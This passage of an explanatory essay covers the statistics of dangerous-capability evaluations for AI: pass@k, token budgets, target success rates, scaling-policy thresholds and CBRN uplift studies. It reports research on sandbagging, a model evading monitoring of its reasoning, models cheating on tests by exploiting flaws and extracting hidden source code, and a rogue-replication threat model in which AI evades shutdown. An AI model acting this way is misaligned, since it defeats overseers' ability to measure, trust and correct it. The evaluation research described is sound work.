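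In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used Claude models and automatically generated requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

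For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, much as a probit analysis extends the middle of a curve into its tail. The normal fit had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. The gap was wider for forecasts of how many queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability, where the normal fit was off by 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten and the extreme-value method by about 0.8. The extreme-value method discards most of the data because it uses only the ten highest scores, but in these tests the middle of the distribution predicted the tail poorly.

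In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. But an answer can contain the keyword without being useful, and the researchers did not test what happens when attackers adapt their queries to the model.

A single dangerous task has no ready-made population of queries. An evaluator could use different prompts for the task as the queries, but would then need many long runs with each prompt to measure its elicitation probability.

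### Repeated attempts

Someone who can try a task repeatedly may need only one success. If attempts are independent and each has a chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 100 runs produce no successes, p could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. To show that k attempts have at most a 10% chance of producing a success, an evaluator needs 29 blocks of k attempts with no successes, or 2,900 runs for k = 100.

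Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict the average pass@k over a set of problems from far fewer than k attempts at each. In their tests, the common method of plotting pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They instead assume that success rates vary between problems according to a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts of successes and failures.

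How the attempts are divided among problems matters here too. Kazdan and colleagues derive an ideal allocation for a simpler estimator, which gives the most attempts to problems with a success rate near 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 for k = 1,000. A model is almost certain to solve a problem within 1,000 attempts if it succeeds a quarter of the time, so studying such problems further adds nothing. The evaluator doesn't know the rates in practice, so Kazdan and colleagues always attempt the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts.

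They checked the predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and harmful requests. Their method's predictions came closest to the measured rates across the models and datasets.

The beta distribution also gives an estimate for a problem with no successes. If its parameters are 0.2 and 2, the average success rate is 9%, and 20 failures on one problem lower the estimate for that problem to 0.9%. Most of that information comes from the other problems, so the estimate's reliability depends on how closely they resemble the dangerous task. AISI has published a related statistical method, HiBayES, for data with repeated runs nested within tasks and subject areas.

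When attempts are not independent, the formula can predict too little success or too much. An agent that learns from its mistakes will do better than predicted, a case Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude. Attempts may also keep failing for the same reason, which makes success less likely than the formula predicts. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs of several models on 290 hard mathematics problems. Together the models solved 165, and 140 of those were solved in at least two of the groups of runs, so trying another model mostly solved the same problems again.

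### Budget as the dose

An evaluator can also treat an agent's computing budget as the stimulus level. The budget is usually measured in tokens, which are words or word fragments that the model reads or writes. A low percentile is then the smallest budget at which a small share of runs succeed.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Two curves through those points give quite different budgets elsewhere:

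| Success rate | Budget if each doubling adds equally (tokens) | Budget on a probit curve (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 million | 0.3 million |
| 10% | 3.8 million | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 660 million | 230 million |

Unlike in a detonator test, the evaluator can measure the threshold in a successful run by recording how much of its budget the agent had used when it succeeded. This is similar to the digitalis assay that Finney described, in which the drug is infused slowly into a cat, though an agent that knows its budget may pace itself differently. A failed run shows only that the threshold is above the cap.

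GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. On average, the fastest of 12 runs falls at about the 8th percentile, but the true share of runs that would succeed for $50 or less could be anywhere from 0.2% to 26%. Stopping runs at a low-percentile cost can also make each success more expensive. If 8% of runs succeed by $50, stopping every run there would cost about $650 per success, compared with a median of $168 for letting a run finish.

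Irregular therefore recommends cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the cap rises, this figure should fall at first because more runs succeed, then rise because the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can look for the minimum when choosing a budget, though an attacker with more money could exceed that budget.

A token cap can hide a model's ability to do a task reliably. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens when it measures cyber time horizons, partly because success rates without a cap are too high to calculate a time horizon. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

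### Systems that hold back

A larger budget doesn't help if a system deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. They study this by training models to hide an ability. A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a secret password. A circuit-broken model is trained in a way that disrupts its internal processing.

No single method reliably recovers the hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on versions of the Mistral model. With a password-locked version, showing the model five worked examples gave 58% accuracy, while retraining all its weights gave 28%. With a circuit-broken version, the examples gave 27% and retraining gave 58%. An evaluator who doesn't know how a system's ability is hidden has to try several methods and treat the best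 score as a lower bound on that ability.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that altering the internal activity of eleven password-locked models recovered hidden abilities as well as retraining did, but the method recovered nothing from circuit-broken models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities may be even harder to recover from models that sandbag of their own accord. That project had only ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often auditors would miss a hidden ability.

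More failures don't reduce this uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is holding back and would fail every test run. If a system doing its best had a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 runs, then 100 failures raise the probability that the system is holding back to 18%. If it is holding back, the 3% upper bound doesn't limit how often it could succeed if it tried.

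## Which percentile a dangerous-capability evaluation should target

Even an evaluator who is sure that a system is trying its best has to decide which success rate matters. AI developers promise to act when a system reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice build a weapon. A system that completes a dangerous task once in 20 attempts is not clearly able or unable to do it, so evaluators need a rule for such cases. There are reasonable arguments for targeting a low success rate, a high one or the midpoint, and for not targeting a rate at all.

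### A low success rate

The case for targeting a low success rate is that one success can be enough to cause the harm and attempts are easy to repeat. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, someone who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^14), and someone who tries 45 times has a 90% chance. An evaluator who looks only at the midpoint could miss this danger.

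The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, that the attacker recognises a success, and that a failure does not stop the attacker from trying again.

Independence is doubtful because a 5% average can arise in several ways:

| How the 5% average arises | Success within 1 attempt | Within 14 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 5% | 51% | 99% |
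| A fifth of tasks have a 25% chance, the rest none | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| One task in 20 always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Test results often don't show whether an agent rarely succeeds at a task or never does. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 5% chance of success on each run would fail all six 74% of the time.

But an attacker who is stuck on one task may be able to switch to another. Suppose that a given AI system always breaks into 5% of company networks and always fails on the rest. An attacker who uses it 14 times on one randomly chosen network has a 5% chance of getting in, while an attacker who uses it once on each of 14 randomly chosen networks has a 51% chance of getting into at least one. So the independence objection is strong only when the attacker needs one particular target.

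Whether an attacker can recognise a success depends on the kind of harm. Someone who breaks into a network knows it at once, but someone who asks for a weapon design without the expertise to write one usually can't tell a working design from a plausible failure. Fourteen designs that each have a 5% chance of working then help no more than one, because the attacker has to pick one to carry out. With even a crude check that accepts every working design and one in 10 faulty ones, 34% of the accepted designs work, compared with 5% of all designs.

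Failures can also end a campaign, because defenders notice them or the attacker runs out of money. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure has a chance a of ending the campaign, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)a).

With p = 5% and a = 20%, this is 21%, however patient the attacker is. Solving for p gives the success rate per attempt at which a whole campaign becomes worrying:

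| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Success rate per attempt for a 10% campaign | For a 50% campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

The argument for a low rate is therefore convincing for attempts that take few resources, are anonymous and are easy to check, as many cyberattacks are. It is much weaker for a plot that gets only one try. It also doesn't justify choosing 5% in particular, since even a rate of 0.1% may be too high when an attacker loses almost nothing by failing.

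### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

Anthropic set a low required success rate in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which counted a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in 10 tries. A model reached the warning level for autonomous abilities if it passed at least half of the tasks. The five example tasks, meant to take a human expert about two to eight hours each, included writing a simple computer worm and exploiting a vulnerable website. Each attempt had a computing budget of roughly $1,000.

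Anthropic expected that developers could easily improve a model with a 10% pass rate until it passed much more often, and it didn't rely on the repeated-attempts calculation. As a further precaution, it set the share of tasks at 50% so that a model would trigger the alarm before it became dangerous.

The rule doesn't draw a sharp line at 10%. Even if a model has the same chance on every task, luck decides how many tasks it passes:

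| True success rate on every task | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 1% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The alarm has a 50% chance of sounding when a model's true rate is 6.7%. At a true rate of 10%, it still fails to sound almost a quarter of the time.

These rules are in an appendix to the policy. The main text refers to a "50% aggregate success rate", which could also mean that half of all attempts succeed. A model that succeeds at every task 10% of the time would usually trigger the appendix's rule but would almost never succeed in half of its attempts.

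A low target gives an early warning only if developers test a model while its success rate is still low. The reported results for OpenAI's models on AISI's Zero Energy range went straight from failure on every attempt to success on every attempt, so a rule set at 10% would have given no earlier warning than one set at 90%.

### High reliability

The premise of the opposite argument is that a dangerous plan has many steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a 50-step plan succeeds 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. On this view, an agent that completes half of its tasks is too unreliable to be dangerous, and evaluators should target the 95% or 99% horizon.

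METR reasoned partly in this way when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It considered two routes to catastrophe. In one, AI systems make AI researchers more than 10 times as fast. In the other, called rogue replication, they acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people and evade shutdown.

METR argued that a tenfold speed-up requires almost full automation, because checking an AI's code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would. Rogue replication would have to survive scrutiny by police and fraud investigators, which requires far more robustness than a test with no opponents. METR also noted that agents that solved hour-long coding problems still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

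Part of the disagreement with the low-rate argument disappears once both sides say whether they mean the whole plan or a single step. If each step of a 50-step plan has a 94% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 5% chance. A low target for the whole plan and a high target for each step can therefore describe the same system.

Each step can also be less reliable if the agent can correct its mistakes. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of success and the agent can retry a failed step once. If it notices every failure, the 50-step plan succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 8% without retries. If it notices half of them, the plan succeeds 26% of the time. An evaluator who multiplies success rates from separate tests could therefore badly underestimate an agent that checks its own work.

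Covert action is the strongest argument for a high target, because a single failure may expose the system. The chance that a failure ends the campaign, as used in the campaign formula, is then close to 100%. But this chance depends on the defenders and can fall as AI systems get better at hiding. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. If monitors miss most failed attempts, covert action becomes another case in which the system can fail and try again with little consequence.

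A high target also gives a later warning. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, a ratio of 5.4. METR's report compares trends in which horizons double every four or seven months. At those rates, if the ratio stays the same, agents reach 80% success at a given task length about 10 to 17 months after they reach 50%. The same fitted curve implies that they reach 5% success about 21 to 36 months before 50%, although the 5% horizon is far outside the tested range.

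The delay is harmless if the danger requires reliability and the safeguards are ready. A developer that needs a year to build safeguards can't wait until the 80% horizon reaches the threshold before starting. A 99% target would be hard to use because METR considers the 99% horizon too difficult to measure with its tasks.

### The midpoint plus a safety margin

A developer could instead measure the midpoint and act while it is still well below the dangerous level. Small experiments estimate the midpoint better than any other percentile, and it is the one most often available for comparing systems. Toxicologists do something similar when they apply uncertainty factors to the benchmark dose.

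The difficulty is choosing the size of the margin. Suppose a dangerous task would take a human expert 400 hours, and the developer acts when a system's 50% horizon reaches 20 hours, a margin of a factor of 20. How often the system would succeed at the 400-hour task by then depends on the slope β of its success curve:

| Slope β | Success rate on the 400-hour task | Margin needed to keep that rate at 5% |
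|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 7 |
| 1.0 | 4.8% | 19 |
| 0.6 (about the slope for Opus 4.6) | 14% | 135 |

A fixed margin therefore stops being valid when the slope changes. This matters in practice because a new model's curve can be flatter than the curve used to set the margin, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5.

Adjusting the margin to each system's own slope amounts to estimating its 5% horizon, with the same uncertainty. Assuming a shared slope gives every system the same margin, but an error in that slope affects all of them. A very cautious developer could plan for a flatter curve than any it expects. With β = 0.5, the margin would be 361, and the developer would have to act once the 50% horizon reached about 1 hour 7 minutes, a level GPT-5 had already passed in 2025.

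METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used a different kind of margin, based on how fast horizons might grow. METR simulated many growth paths for OpenAI's models, allowed for the company having similar models in-house before release, and took the 97.5th percentile. This gave a worst-case 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too short for a catastrophe by either route.

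The calculation covered only OpenAI and assumed no major breakthrough. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon on an expanded task suite, almost reaching METR's worst case for OpenAI two months early.

The older suite could not have confirmed a 20-hour horizon. METR constructed a hypothetical agent whose performance on each task was the best any real agent achieved. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed tasks that seemed faulty. A safety margin is of little use if the test has too few difficult tasks to measure a system at the level where the developer has promised to act.

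Even the midpoint depends on what counts as success. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rises from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes if runs in which it exploited flaws in the test count as successes. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting every cheat as a failure isn't obviously the cautious choice for a safety evaluation, because breaking out of a test's limits may itself be a dangerous ability.

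In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured its margin in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods. It aimed to trigger a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 for training that continued during the tests.

A year later Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one subject area had not been explicitly designed to establish this margin. The company couldn't predict the effect of extra training confidently enough with available techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because model abilities were then improving fairly smoothly. But this was another form of the slope problem, because a developer can't interpret a sixfold margin without knowing how quickly the success rate rises with training.

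### No target percentile

The remaining option is to choose a dangerous task and put an upper bound on a system's chance of succeeding at it. The developer still has to decide how low that bound must be.

A bound also stops being useful once a system usually succeeds. The developer then has to show that safeguards will prevent misuse, or that other obstacles remain between the test task and the real harm, and the success rate on the test task provides little evidence of either.

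Policymakers could instead set a limit on expected harm. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that Anthropic's threshold of a 10% pass rate on half the tasks is hard to translate into a risk to society. It suggests limits such as a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe.

Calculating expected harm requires estimates of how many people would try, how often, and with what chance of success. Suppose 20 groups a year each make one attempt, and AI raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. The expected frequency of a catastrophe rises from once in 50 years to once in 10. An evaluation aimed at the 5% point would not detect this difference because both success rates are far below 5%.

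The same calculation shows that a strict limit would be hard to verify by testing. If 20 attempts are to add at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk, AI can raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one in 200,000. Ruling out a rate that small at 95% confidence takes about 600,000 straight failures. In practice, experts would have to estimate most of the inputs, and their figure for the number of attackers alone could easily be wrong by a factor of 10. Readers could still see those assumptions, whereas a pass rate leaves the assumed number of attackers unstated.

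*Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes several ways to judge a model. Developers can compare it with an older model already considered safe, test for an ability that would remove an important obstacle to harm, or simulate much of an attack. They can then combine the measured effect with the number of potential attackers and their real-world chances of success. According to the guidance, there is no agreed method for this last step. The guidance recommends safety margins where direct evidence is limited.

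Anthropic has moved away from pass rates too. It replaced the original version of its policy in October 2024 and completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The capability thresholds in the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contain no pass rates. For weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation concerns the probability of harm but gives no number for it.

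Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, but not a success rate. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to plausibly double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with what Anthropic would expect without a significant contribution from AI. If effective computing scale grew ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that the model did not meet the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The policy allows such a decision because it covers progress the company expects as well as progress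 it has observed.

A forecast can give more warning than any percentile measured on a finished model, but it is harder for an outsider to check. Under the 2023 rule, anyone with access to the model and the tasks could count the passes. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the AI research threshold had come to require more subjective assessments than it would like. This difficulty matters beyond one company because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

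### Average users and exceptional ones

When the danger comes from people using AI, the evaluator has to choose a percentile of people as well. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without a model. They usually compare averages, but one unusually capable user might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a study by researchers at Amazon and a consultancy in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only public tools such as a search engine, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

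To show "material uplift", the model had to improve at least one average rating by 10% of the scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant for both new and revised plans. A separate test was whether at least 10% of sampled conversations contained expert-level instruction. To assess reliability, Gupta and colleagues compared the experts' average estimate of a plan's chance of success with how often known plots had succeeded. The table gives the main results. Its reliability figures are for delivering a weapon or, in the nuclear case, stolen material.

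| Domain | Expert-level conversations | Estimated chance of delivery | Level required, from past plots | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The 10% rule for conversations flagged all four domains, while the comparison of averages flagged only one. But the conversation test has no control group, so it measures how well the model instructed people, not how much it helped beyond a search engine. Amazon reduced the radiological risk before wider release, and a follow-up test no longer exceeded the limits.

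The reliability rule requires a higher chance of delivery for some weapons than for others. Past chemical plots often led to the use of a weapon, so an AI-assisted chemical plan counts as reliable only if its estimated chance of delivery is at least 55%. A radiological plan needs only 7%, and all four domains would have met or exceeded a 7% limit. Past frequencies are a questionable basis for deciding how much help is dangerous, because weapons that attackers already find easier to use get a higher limit. These frequencies can also be imprecise. The radiological figure comes from three uses in 42 plots, which is consistent with a true rate from 1.5% to 19%.

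An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the model raises the chance of success by 90 percentage points for 2% of novices and does nothing for the rest. The average rises by only 1.8 points, far below the 10-point requirement. A group of 45 people also has a 40% chance of including nobody who benefits.

The average can still be the right quantity to measure, but the 10-point requirement in this example is much too high. If 1,000 attackers resemble the study's participants, an average rise of 1.8 points means 18 more successes, whether the benefit is spread evenly or limited to a few.

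The tail matters more when attackers are not typical participants. If people who benefit from the model are five times as common among attackers as among participants, the average rise among attackers is 9 points. The tail also matters when the study measures quality instead of the chance of success, because a plan can have high average accuracy and still fail from one fatal error.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, similarly distinguish the worst-case uplift for determined attackers from the average improvement for typical users. They propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it. On this measure, a rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold uplift, although it would fail Gupta and colleagues' 10-point test. But a rise from one in a million to five in a million is also fivefold, so the ratio should be reported with the absolute rates.

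Experiments usually have too little data to measure the tail directly. A group of 45 participants has only a 36% chance of including anyone from the most capable 1% of the population, and a 95% chance requires 299 participants. It is more practical to recruit people who resemble likely attackers and give them more time and training, because this brings the group's average closer to the tail value the evaluation targets.

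### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to err on the side of including too many models in further testing, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running extra tests. This difference mainly affects how much evidence an evaluator should demand after deciding which success rate is dangerous, rather than which success rate to target.

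If missing a dangerous system is R times as bad as a false alarm, acting has the lower expected loss whenever the probability that the system is dangerous is above 1/(1 + R). For example, if R is 99, the developer should act at any probability above 1%.

For example, an evaluator might consider a 10% success rate dangerous and a 1% rate acceptable, and give a new system a 20% chance of being at 10% and an 80% chance of being at 1%. After 29 failures in 29 runs, the probability that the system is dangerous is 1.6%, so the developer should still act. After 44 straight failures it is 0.4%, which is low enough to proceed. The 29 failures rule out a 10% rate at 95% confidence, and the 44 failures rule it out at 99%. The greater harm from a missed danger has therefore raised the required confidence level without changing the 10% success rate that counts as dangerous.

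If the evaluator had responded by lowering the target to 1%, ruling it out at 95% confidence would have taken 299 straight failures. That might be the right test for someone who can make hundreds of cheap attempts, but it answers a different question. (The severity of the harm can still affect the target, by changing how large a chance of success over a whole campaign is tolerable.)

Demanding more confidence also produces more false alarms unless the evaluator changes the test:

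| Test | Chance of catching a system with a 10% success rate | Chance of a false alarm at a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 runs, no successes allowed | 95% | 25% |
| 44 runs, no successes allowed | 99% | 36% |
| 81 runs, up to two successes allowed | 99% | 5% |

If a false alarm in an early screen leads only to another round of testing, the screen can use the strictest rule. The 81-run test may be worth running when a false alarm would delay a release, which is a more serious consequence.

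The same trade-off applies to uplift studies. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, instead of the 80% that researchers often accept. This takes about two thirds more participants. They keep the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, which equals the 5% chance of missing an uplift of that size. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, their argument would also support accepting more false alarms.

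Gupta and colleagues' rule, by contrast, favors avoiding false alarms. It uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this can hide real risks. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect in a single comparison, correcting for 20 comparisons cuts that chance to about 41%. The chance falls to 17% if the effect must also be significant in two independent datasets, which approximates the requirement for both new and revised plans.

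Without the correction, testing 20 measures would often produce a false alarm by chance. A developer could avoid most of the loss the correction causes by choosing one main measure before the study starts, such as the estimated chance that the whole plan succeeds, and using the others only to decide what to test next.
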